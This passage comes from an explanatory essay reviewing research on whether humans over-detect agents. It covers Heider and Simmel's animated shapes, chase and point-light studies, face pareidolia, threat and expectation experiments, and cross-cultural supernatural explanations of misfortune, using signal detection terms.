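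Heider and Simmel told the other two groups to treat the shapes as people. Of the 36 women who saw the film forwards, 35 called the large triangle aggressive or something similar, 33 said the disc went into the rectangle to hide or because it was afraid, and half thought two men were fighting over a woman. The other 44 saw the film backwards, and their stories varied far more. One woman saw the large triangle as Man, the disc as Woman, the small triangle as Evil and the rectangle as Fate. Another thought the large triangle was a prisoner whom the disc had come to kill.

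Since these 80 women were following instructions, their answers are poor evidence that anyone sees agents unprompted. The first group's answers are better evidence, but they come from 34 students who watched a single film. Heider and Simmel had no comparison film in which the shapes drifted like leaves, so viewers had no chance to make a correct rejection, and nobody can calculate d′ or c from the results. They wrote that they wanted to know how answers depended on the display, not whether the answers were correct.

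### Who moved whom?

Heider and Simmel explained most of the viewers' answers by which shape they took to be the origin of a movement. When the large triangle touches the small one and stops, and the small one starts moving in the same direction, viewers see the large triangle hit the small one. When the film is played backwards, they see the small triangle hit the large one, because the order of events is reversed.

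The door is different because it and the shape start moving together. Yet viewers always saw the shape move the door, whether the film ran forward or backward. Heider and Simmel attributed this to the rest of the film, where the shapes move by themselves but the door moves only when a shape touches it. They expected people to see the door push the triangle if the door had moved alone elsewhere in the film and the triangle never had. They didn't make that film, but later researchers still list the cue they identified, movement that starts without a push.

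Viewers also saw one shape react to another at a distance. Inside the rectangle, the large triangle rushes at the disc, and the disc darts to another corner before the triangle arrives. Nothing has touched the disc, so a push can't explain its movement. Viewers said the disc moved because it wanted to get away.

The same movement can look like different acts. When two animals run in single file through high grass, a dog behind a rabbit seems to be chasing it, but a small rabbit behind a big one seems to be following. In the backwards film, the disc and the small triangle move behind the large triangle. The women readily saw the shapes as agents, but four said that the pair were chasing the large triangle and five said that it was leading them, depending on the characters they had already given the shapes. One of the five had decided that the large triangle was a good businessman showing the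 others his house.

Willard and Russell-Wilks report that later experimenters changed or removed single cues in displays like this one. They say that losing any one of the cues stops people from seeing agents and makes the events very hard to interpret. That would be surprising if people had a detector that responds to slight evidence.

### Chases

Chases are convenient to study because the experimenter knows which shape, if any, is pursuing another, and so can mark viewers' answers right or wrong. In 2009 Tao Gao, George Newman and Brian Scholl varied what they called chasing subtlety, the maximum angle by which the chaser may stray from the most direct path to its target. At 0 degrees the chaser always heads straight for the target, and at 30 degrees it may head up to 30 degrees to either side.

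Some geometry shows why this is a useful way to weaken a cue. Suppose that the chaser picks each heading at random from the permitted range, and the target keeps still. For each centimetre the chaser travels, it gets closer by an average of

sin θ / θ

centimetres, where θ is the permitted angle in radians (and the target is far enough away that its direction hardly changes). That is 0.95 at 30 degrees, 0.83 at 60 and 0.64 at 90. At 180 degrees, it is zero, and the chaser is simply wandering. So a chaser with 90 degrees of freedom still approaches at nearly two thirds of full speed, though it spends half its time heading more than 45 degrees off course. It is pursuing its target, but it doesn't look much like it. A viewer who relies on straight approaches would miss this agent, as a mouse might miss a stalking cat.

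Gao, Newman and Scholl also varied the direction the chaser faces, and Gao, Gregory McCarthy and Scholl studied facing direction again in 2010. Facing and pursuit usually go together in animals, but a display can separate them. For example, an experimenter could have arrowheads drift at random while always pointing at the same disc. Seeing them as hunting the disc would be a false alarm about pursuit, caused by the direction the arrowheads face.

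People also have to search for a chase when there are many shapes on the screen. *Linking perceptual animacy to attention* compared finding a chase with finding objects of identical colour, and each object added to the display slowed the search for a chase twice as much. Viewers had to check the objects a few at a time. This hardly mattered in the 1944 film, which had three shapes. In a crowded scene, though, people can overlook an agent that they would recognise at once if they looked at it, so they are not always monitoring the whole scene for chases.

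### Twelve points of light

The Swedish psychologist Gunnar Johansson found that people can recognise a person from movement alone, without seeing a face or body. His displays, known as point-light walkers, contain only a few moving lights placed at the joints. A still frame looks like a scatter of dots, but once the dots move, people see somebody walking and can judge a good deal about the walker's social characteristics.

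*I see moving people* (Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol, 2026), a review of this work, reports that recognition depends on dots at the ends of the limbs and short intervals between frames, and that a walker is harder to recognise upside down. Nikolaus Troje and Cord Westhoff scrambled the positions of the dots, which destroyed the shape of the body. People could still judge which way the walker was going, but not when the display was also inverted. So one small cue in the movement of single dots may be enough, as long as it is the right way up. This fits badly with Willard and Russell-Wilks's claim that people need every cue at once, although judging a walker's direction is a narrower task than seeing a person.

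Newborn babies and chicks also respond to this kind of movement, and inversion affects even chicks with no experience. A chick that has never seen another animal walk must have inherited this sensitivity, because it had no chance to learn it. This is good evidence that selection has equipped some animals to notice others, but not that chicks see animals too often. The response is not completely fixed, since it uses attention and people report more walkers when they expect them.

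### Faces in objects

Face pareidolia is seeing a face in something that has none, such as a tree or a piece of fruit. It doesn't require movement. It is the best candidate for a false alarm in this field, because the object is certainly not a face.

In *Rapid and dynamic processing of face pareidolia in the human brain*, Wardle, Taubert and colleagues (2020) investigated at what point people mistake an object for a face. The brain might respond quickly to a rough pattern of features, or people might first recognise a piece of toast and then, on reflection, reinterpret two burnt spots as eyes. The researchers collected 32 photographs each of objects with an illusory face, similar objects without one, and human faces. Twenty people rated how easily they could see a face in each photograph, from 0 to 10. The average ratings were 6.3 for the illusory faces, 0.7 for the similar objects and almost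 10 for the human faces.

Other volunteers then looked at the pictures while the researchers recorded their brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which shows where activity occurs, and magnetoencephalography, which shows when. The volunteers only had to say which way each picture was tilted, which did not require them to look for faces. The researchers trained a computer program to identify the type of picture from a person's brain activity, and tested it on new pictures. It could distinguish illusory faces from matching objects using activity in two areas that specialise in faces, but not using activity in areas that respond mainly to objects or scenes.

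The program was best at telling illusory faces from objects about 160 milliseconds after a picture appeared. The first peak for real faces came at the same time, so the quick explanation looks right. Real faces also had a second peak at about 260 milliseconds, which illusory faces lacked. By about 250 milliseconds, the brain's activity for toast with a face resembled its activity for ordinary toast.

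Wardle and colleagues conclude that the first stage favours "sensitivity over selectivity", meaning that it catches as many faces as possible but produces more false alarms. This is a negative c, not a high d′. The first stage is probably the closest thing to Barrett's device yet found in a brain. But the researchers chose the 32 objects because they looked like faces, so the result can't show how often people make this mistake. The matching objects scored close to zero, which suggests that most objects do not trigger the detector.

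The correction is also incomplete. Brain activity changes to match what the object is, but people can still see a face in it. The 20 raters gave illusory faces a score of 6.3, and no time limit explains that score, so they could still see the faces well after a quarter of a second.

Monkeys respond to these pictures too. Macaques look longer at objects with illusory faces, and their eyes move over them much as they do over real faces. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* (Sharma, Vinken and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason for caution before concluding that monkeys also see faces in toast, and that the habit is older than humankind. The study used recordings from two brain regions in eight macaques. Many cells in these regions respond more to faces than to other things, and these cells also responded more to 100 objects with illusory faces than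 to 100 matching objects.

The researchers then cut each picture into quarters and shuffled them, so that people no longer saw a face. The monkeys' cells still preferred the pictures that had contained illusory faces. Most of the preference came from the quarters with the "eyes", which on their own are just round parts of objects. How facelike people found a picture explained about 2% of the variation in the cells' responses in one region and almost none in the other. So the cells may respond to eye-like spots wherever they occur, and whether monkeys experience seeing a face is still unknown.

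People need the whole arrangement of features to see a face in an object. *Dynamic brain communication underwriting face pareidolia* reports that turning the picture upside down severely weakens the illusion, although every feature is still there. Chimpanzees may be closer to macaques than to people in this respect. Tomonaga (2025), in *I've just seen a face*, notes that earlier work suggested chimpanzees respond automatically to top-heavy patterns, but it remained unclear how far they also search actively for faces, as people do when they look for shapes in clouds.

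### Seeing as and believing

People can have the impression of a face when they look at a cloud without believing that the cloud is one. If they believed it, they would be ready to act and reason accordingly, for instance by expecting the cloud to blink. People can also believe that a moth is on a tree trunk because a friend points to it, even though they still can't make it out.

Willard and Russell-Wilks use this distinction to challenge the usual reading of the 1944 film. They argue that nobody watching it believed the triangles were alive, and that the viewers' stories of love and fear were partly figures of speech. They add that Heider and Simmel made the shapes move as agents do, and that only living things and things designed to mimic them move that way. On their reading, the viewers detected the experimenters' minds and described the scene they thought the experimenters wanted to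 portray.

The point about design is persuasive. Heider and Simmel moved the cardboard shapes with purposes of their own, so a viewer who sees purpose in the film is not simply wrong. Like the child at the puppet show, the viewer may be wrong about where the agent's boundary lies. Willard and Russell-Wilks are probably also right about belief, although Heider and Simmel never asked whether the shapes were alive. One woman's answer supports Willard and Russell-Wilks. She called the small triangle and the disc lovers in a two-dimensional world, "no doubt", and regretted that she had not caught their exact conversation.

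A defender of HADD can accept all of this. Barrett's theory allows people to reject the detector's output, and the viewers saw a fight even though they knew the shapes were not alive. An impression that people can't prevent may direct their eyes, as illusory faces direct the eyes of macaques, or make them jump before they have time to think. A believer in forest spirits may also remember the impression later and tell others about it.

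This reply shows that seeing agents is involuntary, which few people dispute, but not that people see too many of them. People also can't help seeing a real dog as a dog, and they are right to see one. The reply also doesn't explain why a believer's impression would survive the quick correction, though poor viewing conditions might. Wardle and colleagues showed clear photographs in which the object was easy to identify, whereas somebody who glimpses a face between dark trees may never get a good enough look to tell what it is. But Willard and Russell-Wilks point out that a face alone does not persuade people that a thing is alive. Even small children know that their human-looking dolls are not alive.

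### What the cues track

These cues are features that animals reliably had in the places where human ancestors and their relatives lived. Things that started moving by themselves, turned to follow other things or had two eyes above a mouth were nearly always animals, so selection could favour creatures that noticed these features. The features are still neither necessary nor sufficient for having goals. A recorded chase shows them although nothing in the recording adjusts to its surroundings, and a thermostat adjusts to the temperature without showing any of them.

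How well a cue works depends on what else is around. Imagine someone who says "animal" whenever a thing starts moving by itself. Suppose that in a forest 90% of animals show this cue while in view, but only 1% of other moving things do, such as leaves that seem to move before the observer feels any wind. In a town with automatic doors, toys and screens, suppose that 30% of the other moving things show it. (These figures are invented.)

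| Place | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c | Chance that a thing with the cue is an animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 90% | 1% | 3.61 | +0.52 | 48% |
| Town | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 | 3% |

The last column assumes that one moving thing in 100 is an animal in both places. The observer follows the same rule in the forest and in the town, but a psychologist who tested this person only in the town would find a leaning towards "animal", and one who tested only in the forest would find the opposite. Screens and cardboard triangles are like the town, because a film that imitates the movements of animals can make people see agents even if the cues they rely on rarely misled anyone in the forest.

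## Are people biased towards detecting agents?

Testing whether people are biased towards seeing agents requires a comparison with displays that contain no agent, which Heider and Simmel lacked. Maij, van Schie and van Elk (2019), in *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device*, ran six experiments with this comparison in Amsterdam, with 233 people, mostly students. They also tried to frighten the participants, because Barrett had predicted that danger makes the detector more active, so frightened people should report more agents that aren't there.

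### Six attempts to frighten people

Four of the experiments used point-light walkers. Half of the two-second videos contained twelve dots moving like the joints of someone on a treadmill, and the other half contained the same moving dots in scrambled positions. The researchers hid these dots among 48, 96 or 192 stray ones and asked people whether they had seen a human agent. In another experiment, people judged whether shapes like Heider and Simmel's were moving intentionally. In the last experiment, they listened to bursts of white noise, half of which contained a man's voice saying a Dutch number.

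| Experiment | People analysed | Threat | Comparison | Anxiety on a scale of 1 to 5 (threat, comparison) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, walkers | 30 | Pictures of snakes, guns and knives | Pictures of skydivers and fireworks | Not measured |
| 1b, walkers | 32 | The same pictures | Pictures of dirty toilets and cockroaches | 1.87, 2.00 |
| 2a, walkers | 31 | Penderecki's *Threnody* | Grieg's "Morning Mood" | 2.55, 1.87 |
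| 2b, walkers | 58 | The same music | The same music as in 2a | Not reported |
| 3, shapes | 37 | The same music | The same music as in 2a | 1.49, 1.13 |
| 4, voices | 31 | A dark basement in virtual reality | A desert in virtual reality | 2.82, 1.80 |

No threat shifted people's response bias towards "agent". In all five experiments with walkers or voices, people were biased towards answering "absent", whether or not they were frightened. The basement frightened them most, but if anything they reported slightly fewer voices there than in the desert.

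Across the experiments, people reported an agent on 26.1% of the trials that had none. Maij and colleagues take this as support for the idea that people easily detect agents in ambiguous material. But the false alarm rate can't show a bias by itself. People in the first experiment answered correctly on about two trials in three. Someone with that score who raises false alarms on 26% of the empty trials must also miss about 40% of the walkers. Most of their errors are therefore misses, and c is about +0.2, a bias towards reporting no agent.

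The experiments are weaker as a test of fear. In the second experiment, pictures of guns made people no more anxious than pictures of dirty toilets, so it compared two equally mild conditions. Nobody checked whether the pictures in the first experiment made people anxious. The threats also had nothing to do with the agents, since horror music may unsettle a listener but doesn't make a stick figure on a treadmill dangerous. The researchers planned for an effect as large as one that van Elk found with a similar task in 2013. An experiment in which 30 people go through both conditions will usually detect a difference of half a standard deviation, but will often miss a smaller one.

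People may have leaned towards "absent" because they expected few walkers. Half of the trials contained one, so the best c was zero, but people were told only that a walker might or might not be present. For someone who thought three in ten videos contained a walker, the best c would have been 0.85 with a d′ of 1. If people did expect few walkers, their leaning was a sensible response to that belief and is little evidence of how readily they see agents elsewhere.

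### Did somebody mean it?

The experiment with shapes was the exception. People saw purpose in 96.2% of the videos in which shapes chased each other or otherwise acted together, 10.3% of those in which shapes bounced off walls and each other, and 55.1% of those in which shapes moved at random. Maij and colleagues describe the resulting bias towards seeing intention as small and close to zero. It seems larger than that, because applying the formula to the pooled percentages gives a c of −0.66, although averaging each person's own c would give a somewhat different figure. Only one video in three showed intentional movement, so people would have made the fewest mistakes with a slight bias against seeing intention, at a c of about +0.3.

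This is the best evidence for over-detection in the six experiments, but the random videos weren't entirely random. The shapes could not touch, because they would have seemed to pass through one another. Shapes that keep moving and never collide may seem to avoid each other, much as viewers in 1944 saw the disc dodge the large triangle. Some of the 55.1% may therefore reflect a reasonable reading of a misleading cue. When the shapes plainly obeyed the laws of physics, few people saw any purpose in their movement.

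Some researchers had already suggested that the bias concerns intentions more than agents. Lisdorf proposed in 2007 that people have a hypersensitive detector of intentions, and Rosset argued in *It's No Accident* (2008) that people judge actions to be intentional by default. Rosset's claim is easy to confuse with HADD. Someone who sees a man knock over a glass has correctly detected an agent, and can be wrong only about whether he did it on purpose, which would be a mistake in mind attribution. To support HADD, this bias would also have to affect events with no agent in them, such as a branch breaking in the wind.

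An experiment that Carey Morewedge published in 2009 comes closer to this. People played a game in which one player offers to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. They were more likely to think that a human, not a computer, was behind the offers when the outcome was bad for them. This fits one finding from Amsterdam. Among the 130 people who filled in the relevant questionnaires, those who saw the world as more dangerous (agreeing with statements such as "I often fear for my own safety") were more inclined to report agents. The relationship was weak, was one of five that the researchers tested, and didn't grow stronger when people felt threatened.

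### Expectation in place of a detector

Andersen offers a different explanation of false alarms in *Predictive coding in agency detection*. He complains that HADD's proponents describe what sets the device off but not how it works, and so can't say when it should make mistakes. A detector that keeps reporting animals that aren't there would also be a handicap to people hunting large game together. He prefers predictive processing, in which the brain weighs competing guesses about what caused its input. For each guess, it combines how well the guess explains the evidence with how probable the guess was beforehand:

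P(agent | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | agent) × P(agent)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The brain compares this product with the same product for other causes, such as the wind, and people perceive whichever cause comes out most probable.

In Andersen's example, a person's shoe bumps into something at night. In a snake pit the person will probably feel a snake, and in a stone quarry a stone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that snakes are 90% of the things a shoe might hit in the pit and 1% in the quarry. A snake and a stone feel much the same in the dark, so the bump gives no reason to change these estimates. If the person then switches on a torch, and the object is 1,000 times more likely to look as it does if it is a stone than if it is a snake, the chance of a snake falls to just under 1%, even in the pit. Expectations therefore determine what people perceive in the dark but hardly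 matter in good light.

So false detections should be common where people strongly expect agents and can't see or hear well. Agents have no special place in this account. The same person in the quarry would mistake a real snake for a stone, and someone expecting tumbleweed in a mist would see tumbleweed that wasn't there. Andersen proposed the tumbleweed case as a test, since HADD gives no reason to expect false tumbleweed. He also predicted that people who kept visiting an empty virtual world would report fewer agents as they learned that it had none.

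His perceiver resembles the Labeller, so a creature that perceives like this would also need a rule for acting cautiously on improbable dangers.

The two theories are also easier to reconcile than Andersen's argument suggests, because people could inherit an expectation of agents. If natural selection had given everyone a high initial estimate of how likely agents are to be present, people would behave much as if they had Barrett's device. To tell the theories apart, researchers have to change what people expect and see whether their false alarms change too.

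Some early evidence came from the neuroscientist Michael Persinger, who claimed that weak magnetic fields from his "God helmet" made 80% of people feel that somebody was present. Pehr Granqvist and colleagues borrowed the equipment and tested it without letting anyone know when it was on. People reported unusual experiences just as often when it was off, and the most suggestible people reported the most. Persinger said they had used it wrongly, which they denied. A Danish team that included Andersen then told people that a dummy helmet would make them feel a presence, and blocked most of their sight and hearing. Some people felt a presence, and spiritists did so more often than others.

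### Fog, voices and dots

In 2019, Andersen and three colleagues put people in a virtual forest that contained no agents. *Revisiting Feeling of Threat and Agency Detection* (Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen, 2024) reports that people led to expect many agents detected more than people led to expect few, and that people also detected more when it was harder to see and hear. A 2024 study of voices by Szymanek and other colleagues likewise found that expectation and noise together drove what people reported.

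These results support Andersen, but the forest contained no agents, so every detection was a false alarm. The researchers therefore can't calculate d′ or c, or tell whether fog made people readier to report agents or only worse at recognising trees.

The main fault in the Amsterdam experiments was that the threat had nothing to do with the agents. To fix this, Szymanek and colleagues used a similar foggy forest and told everyone that "beings" lived there, but told one group that the beings were hostile and the other that they were neutral. People explored for five minutes and pressed a button whenever they felt they had detected a being. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysis, and excluded 28 people who had guessed the purpose, leaving 199.

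The group that expected hostile beings was more anxious and pressed the button 4.89 times on average, against 3.08 in the other group. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). This isn't evidence of no effect, because the researchers also tested whether the difference was small enough to ignore and could not show that it was. Their 90% confidence interval ran from about 0.3 to 3.2 extra presses in the threatened group, so the result leans the way HADD predicts but is inconclusive. More anxious people also pressed more often, but we can't tell from this correlation whether anxiety made them detect agents or detecting agents made them anxious.

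About a third of people never pressed the button, though the researchers had told them that the forest was inhabited. Most detections came from sounds, and only three reports described seeing a being. Several people realised later that they had heard their own virtual footsteps or seen a stone, and some regretted pressing the button. What people imagined often matched their instructions. One person who expected hostile beings thought of Slenderman, a faceless monster from internet stories, while people who expected neutral ones described cute or shy creatures.

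The footsteps suggest another source of error. Vehar, Potheegadoo and Blanke (2022), in *Linking Agent Detection of Invisible Presences to the Self*, argue that people who feel an unseen presence are misperceiving their own bodies. Blanke's laboratory tests this with a robot. A blindfolded person listening to white noise through headphones makes poking movements with a device in front of them, and a second device reproduces the pokes on their back. When the touch comes up to half a second late, some healthy people feel that somebody is standing behind them. They caused the touch themselves but attribute it to somebody else. On this account, people can make this mistake about the boundary between themselves and others without any readiness to find agents in wind or shadows.

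In 2026, Szymanek and colleagues used displays with and without a walker, which let them measure bias properly. They told 74 people that either 75% or 25% of the videos would contain a walker, when the true figure was 50%, and gave the group told 75% more walkers in the practice session. That group said "yes" more readily. The gap in c between the groups was larger with the most noise (0.53) than with the least (0.27), as Andersen's model predicts. The instruction made no detectable difference to the 26 people who said they had worked out the study's purpose in the first half, so participants were probably not just trying to please the experimenters.

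By the formula for the fewest mistakes, people who fully believed what they were told should have set c at −1.10/d′ in the 75% group and +1.10/d′ in the 25% group, a difference of 2.2/d′. A gap of 0.53 would be large enough only if d′ were above 4, which means hardly ever making a mistake, but people were worst at the task when the gap was 0.53. So they adjusted to the instruction, but far less than they would have if they had trusted it. This may have been wise, since half the videos they watched contained a walker.

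People said "no" more often as the display got noisier, which neither theory predicts. Judging by the reported figures, this happened in both groups. HADD should make people say "yes" when the evidence is unclear. On Andersen's account, people who expect walkers in 75% of the videos should also lean further towards "yes" as the dots become harder to read. In the Amsterdam study of voices, louder noise also made people more inclined to answer that no one was there, although Maij and colleagues say the opposite in their general discussion. People may simply say "yes" when they can make out a figure or a voice, and noise hides both real and imaginary ones.

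A yes-or-no answer doesn't show whether a person saw a walker or saw only dots and guessed. If someone believes that 75% of the videos contain a walker, "yes" is the sensible guess. These experiments show that expectation changes what people report, and the results from the helmet and the forest suggest that it sometimes changes what they experience. None of them shows that people with accurate expectations tend to see agents that aren't there.

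### Do false alarms go with belief?

If false alarms feed belief in spirits, we might expect people who have more of them to believe more. The earlier studies that Andersen reviews gave mixed results. Tapani Riekki and colleagues found in 2013 that religious people and believers in the paranormal were more likely than sceptics to see faces in pictures of objects and scenery. In the same year van Elk found that paranormal believers were more prone than sceptics to report walkers that weren't there when there was little or moderate noise, but not when there was heavy noise, which should have made their expectations matter more. In 2015 he found that believers told faces from houses more accurately than sceptics did.

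Van Elk and colleagues followed this in 2016 with five experiments in which people first read words about humans or about supernatural beings. Only the words about humans helped them detect agents. Religious people differed from others in three of the five experiments. People also showed no general bias towards seeing agents as noise increased.

Later studies with larger samples found less of a connection between belief and bias. In Amsterdam, neither religiosity nor belief in the paranormal predicted response bias. In the foggy forest, button presses were unrelated to any measure of religion, spirituality or belief in supernatural agents. But most participants in these studies were not religious, so the studies were weak tests of the effect of belief. Average religiosity in the Amsterdam experiments was between 1.4 and 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 7. The people who watched the walkers in 2026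 had more varied beliefs, which made that study a fairer test, but belief on its own still explained less than 1% of the variation in bias. More complicated analyses found some connection at high noise, but it disappeared when the researchers looked at each noise level separately.

Defenders of HADD can reply that they never meant to explain why one person is more religious than another. If the device works equally well in everyone, differences in belief must come from something else, such as upbringing. This is fair, but it removes one of the few ways to test the link between detection and religion.

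In 2019 Neil Van Leeuwen and Michiel van Elk suggested that people interpret odd experiences in light of religious beliefs they already hold. Granqvist's work with the helmet supports this, because participants' religiosity predicted how they interpreted what they felt. The foggy forest study with Slendermen and shy creatures also supports it, because a sentence of instruction shaped what people imagined, though the number of detections differed less clearly.

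Andersen also argues that belief comes first, but gives it a larger role. He points out that most religious people never perceive a god. They learn their beliefs from parents, schools and rituals, and they also learn that spirits are likely to be in certain places, such as a burial ground or a haunted house. Prayer and night-time rituals then reduce what people can see and hear. Under these conditions, some people who expect a spirit perceive one, and their accounts strengthen everybody's expectations. Such an experience lasts only if the person can't check it or doesn't try. This may explain why few traditions have ghosts that appear at noon.

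If belief affects only how people interpret what they detect, believers and sceptics should detect presences equally often in a churchyard at night but describe them differently. If belief also affects perception, believers should detect more of them. Neither proposal implies that believers should report more dots walking across a monitor, because no religion teaches people to expect them. The lack of correlations in the laboratory is therefore a much bigger problem for the idea that over-detection produces belief than for the idea that belief produces over-detection. The two proposals also don't explain why people believe in gods that nobody claims to have perceived, which some researchers attribute to the search for explanations.

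### When nothing is at stake

The participants in these experiments lost nothing by missing a walker. If half of the trials contain an agent and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, even the Survivor, who always chooses the policy with the lowest expected loss, would set c at zero. A participant who shows no bias in the laboratory might still run from a rustle in real grass. So if error management theory is only the claim that people take account of how bad each mistake would be, it predicts no bias towards detecting agents in these experiments.

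The results do count against a fixed bias that people apply in every situation. Suppose that someone had inherited the Survivor's threshold, with c at −0.7, and always used it. With a d′ of 1, this person would report an agent on 58% of the empty trials, whereas the people in Amsterdam did so on 26%. If the people in Amsterdam had instead kept the ancestral weighting, with a miss 200 times as bad as a false alarm, but had learned that half of the trials contained an agent, their best c would have been ln(1/200), or −5.3, and they would have said "yes" on practically every trial. People adapt to the task in front of them, and a device that adapted this thoroughly would hardly be hyperactive.

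Real penalties for mistakes would make the experiments more lifelike and the results harder to interpret. Unequal penalties were enough to make Efferson's participants guess red more often, so people facing real penalties could report agents more often without holding distorted beliefs. But an experiment without penalties might never trigger the bias it is meant to detect.

Experimenters could get round this by asking people in a frightening place to estimate the probability that somebody is there and, separately, to choose whether to leave. They would then compare the estimates with how often somebody really was there. If people say 20% when somebody is there 5% of the time, and overestimate like this only when they are frightened, fear has distorted their beliefs. If their estimates are accurate and they leave anyway, they are being careful.

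The experiments also don't rule out a very brief false alarm. In Amsterdam, people watched a two-second video and then had up to ten seconds to answer. By then, the brain would long since have corrected its early response to something facelike. People could therefore be startled without it affecting their answers, though such a brief startle would do little to explain belief in spirits.

The people in the main experiments were Dutch students and Polish, Czech and Slovak volunteers, and probably few of them had ever needed to judge whether a noise came from a dangerous animal. Maij and colleagues note that someone who cycles through a dark forest every day may not expect danger there, while someone who knows forests from films may. If Andersen is right, people who live among dangerous animals should be biased towards detecting them in the places where they are common, and should lose this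 bias after moving to a town. If the bias came from an inherited detector instead, it should be much the same in both places.

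## Why do many societies explain weather and misfortune by the acts of agents?

A person who presses the button in a foggy virtual forest thinks they have just heard or seen somebody, but a farmer who blames a drought on an offended god may only have noticed that it hasn't rained. Beliefs like the farmer's are very common, so a theory of why people believe in gods has to explain them, and it isn't obvious that agent detection can.

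### Six kinds of harm

In 2023 the psychologists Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danica Wilbanks and their colleagues published a study of how common such beliefs are. They searched ethnographic texts from the eighteenth to the twentieth century on 114 non-industrial societies, from hunter-gatherers to the cities of Java, for supernatural explanations of six harmful events. Three of these usually have no human cause (disease, natural hazards such as storms, and food scarcity after a drought), and three do (warfare, murder and theft). The Cayapa of Ecuador, for instance, attributed lightning to a sword-like weapon carried by the Thunder spirit.

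Jackson, Wilbanks and colleagues describe their method in *Supernatural Explanations Across the Globe Are More Common for Natural Than Social Phenomena*, an earlier version that covered 109 societies. Two research assistants read the passages on each event and coded supernatural explanations as absent, uncommon (held by one person or a small group) or common. They recorded "absent" only if the texts mentioned the event, so texts that never mentioned theft did not count as evidence that people explained theft without spirits. Both assistants coded the first 20 societies, and once they agreed often enough, they divided the rest. Wilbanks then checked every decision.

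The researchers summarise the published results in Behavioral Scientist's *God of the Gaps*. The table sets them beside the earlier ones.

| Event | Societies with a supernatural explanation, 2023 study | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | 96% | 92% |
| Food scarcity | 92% | 78% |
| Natural hazards | 90% | 84% |
| Murder | 82% | 45% |
| Warfare | 67% | 49% |
| Theft | 26% | 18% |

Supernatural explanations are more common for the natural events in both versions, but the gap varies by event. In the 2023 figures, murder is not far below storms, and theft is the only event that most societies explained without the supernatural. The figure for murder rose by about 40 societies between the versions. The earlier version left out uncommon explanations, but it found only 38 of them across all six events, so including them would explain most of the rise only if more than half were about murder.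 The researchers may also have changed what they counted as a supernatural explanation of murder.

That could matter. For example, one passage in the earlier version, coded under murder, concerns the Papago of the North American desert, who blamed many fatal illnesses and sudden deaths on witchcraft. This belief treats an illness as a murder rather than explaining a killing such as a stabbing, so it could also count as an explanation of disease.

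Jackson and his colleagues think people turn to supernatural agents when no human agent is apparent. They cite research in which people were more likely to see God's hand in a family's death if a dam broke by itself than if a worker had deliberately released the water. They also found that supernatural explanations of social events such as theft and murder were more common in larger and more urbanised societies, where culprits can more easily remain unknown. The difference could also arise because people in large societies trust each other less, or because more religious professionals there offer to help with wars and thefts for a fee.

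### Does "supernatural" mean "agent"?

The study's definition of "supernatural" includes forces as well as agents. Danica Dillion, one of the researchers, says in *Why We Believe That the Supernatural Causes Natural Events* (Feehly, 2023) that most of the explanations named gods, ancestor spirits or human practitioners of magic, and that some named forces such as karma and the evil eye, but she gives no percentages. The anthropologist George Murdock's classification of beliefs about illness is similarly broad. Its supernatural causes include spirit attacks and witchcraft, which require an agent, and fate and contagion, which don't. *Beliefs and perception of ill-health causation* applies this classification to villages in Ethiopia.

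Some of the examples are hardly explanations. Young (2023), in *Ghosts and gaps*, reports that the Toradja of Indonesia used maize kernels to predict whether a theft would succeed. The Thonga of southern Africa had a medicine that was supposed to ferment through a hole in its container when war was near. The kernels and the medicine were used to predict events, not to cause them, and people could use the medicine without supposing that an agent started the war.

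A witch, on the other hand, is often a neighbour whom everybody knows. People who blame their illness on her credit a real agent with a power she does not have.

The researchers also coded supernatural explanations without asking whether people had natural ones as well. Young mentions that many American Christians regarded the Covid-19 pandemic as divine punishment, so the United States might count as having a supernatural explanation of disease, even though it also has scientific ones. And the texts contain only what ethnographers, mostly Western, thought worth writing down. A visitor may be more likely to record a story about a thunder spirit than a remark that the rains are late this year.

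Jackson and his colleagues checked whether societies that suffered more disease, disasters, hunger or war were more likely to explain them supernaturally, and found no link. The result is more informative for warfare than for disease, because nearly every society had a supernatural explanation of disease, which left little variation to predict.

The results are consistent with theories, including Barrett's, that trace religion to a tendency to perceive agency in nature. But the texts record what people believed, not how they came to believe it. A society might have a storm god because its members react to thunder as though someone were there, or because someone once wondered about storms and thought of an explanation, and the data would look the same in either case.

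### Minds in place of mechanisms

Willard and Russell-Wilks argue for the second of these histories. People want explanations for things that matter to them, and prefer a poor explanation to none. If they know of no mechanism, they use the kind of explanation they know best, that somebody wanted it to happen. Hume gave much the same account. Willard and Russell-Wilks add that people reach this explanation through slow, deliberate thinking, not a reflex of perception, and that generations of believers then elaborate it. If people think a storm is someone's anger, they will ask what caused the anger, and the answers can grow into rules and rituals.

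One argument against treating belief in gods as a reflex is that working out what someone else thinks takes attention. An oversensitive agent detector would take little effort only if people did little in response to its alarms. Someone who senses a predator should run without considering what it wants, whereas believers think a great deal about what their god wants, and they practise doing so. People can also learn new ideas of what a mind is. When missionaries introduced a God who knows everyone's thoughts to a society that held that nobody can know another's, people revised their idea of minds to accommodate him.

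Willard and Russell-Wilks also point out that many gods have no body and that few are thought to hide in bushes. If people came to believe in gods by mistaking things for creatures, we might expect more gods that resemble something glimpsed. This is a good objection to a detector of *agents*, but a weaker one to Barrett's detector of *agency*, which can respond to an event such as a falling sword with no creature in view. Still, it is hard to see what even that detector would respond to in a drought, which lasts for months and, unlike a sword that falls on cue, resembles nothing a person might do.

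Evidence from autism supports the same conclusion. Autistic people often find it harder to read faces and gestures, yet recent research found them no less likely than others to believe in gods. They also tend to anthropomorphise a good deal. So believing in invisible minds doesn't seem to require much skill at reading faces and gestures.

The two theories differ most over what happens when people learn the mechanism behind an event. On Willard and Russell-Wilks's account, knowing the mechanism removes the need to explain the event by a mind, so people should stop using gods to explain whatever science explains. To a large extent, they have done so for weather and infectious disease. In China, rainmaking rituals declined because people came to understand rain differently and no longer found it plausible that a ritual could affect it. Nobody had to demonstrate that the rituals failed. If people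 see agents because of a perceptual reflex, teaching should have less effect, just as people who know that a plug socket isn't a face can still see one in it.

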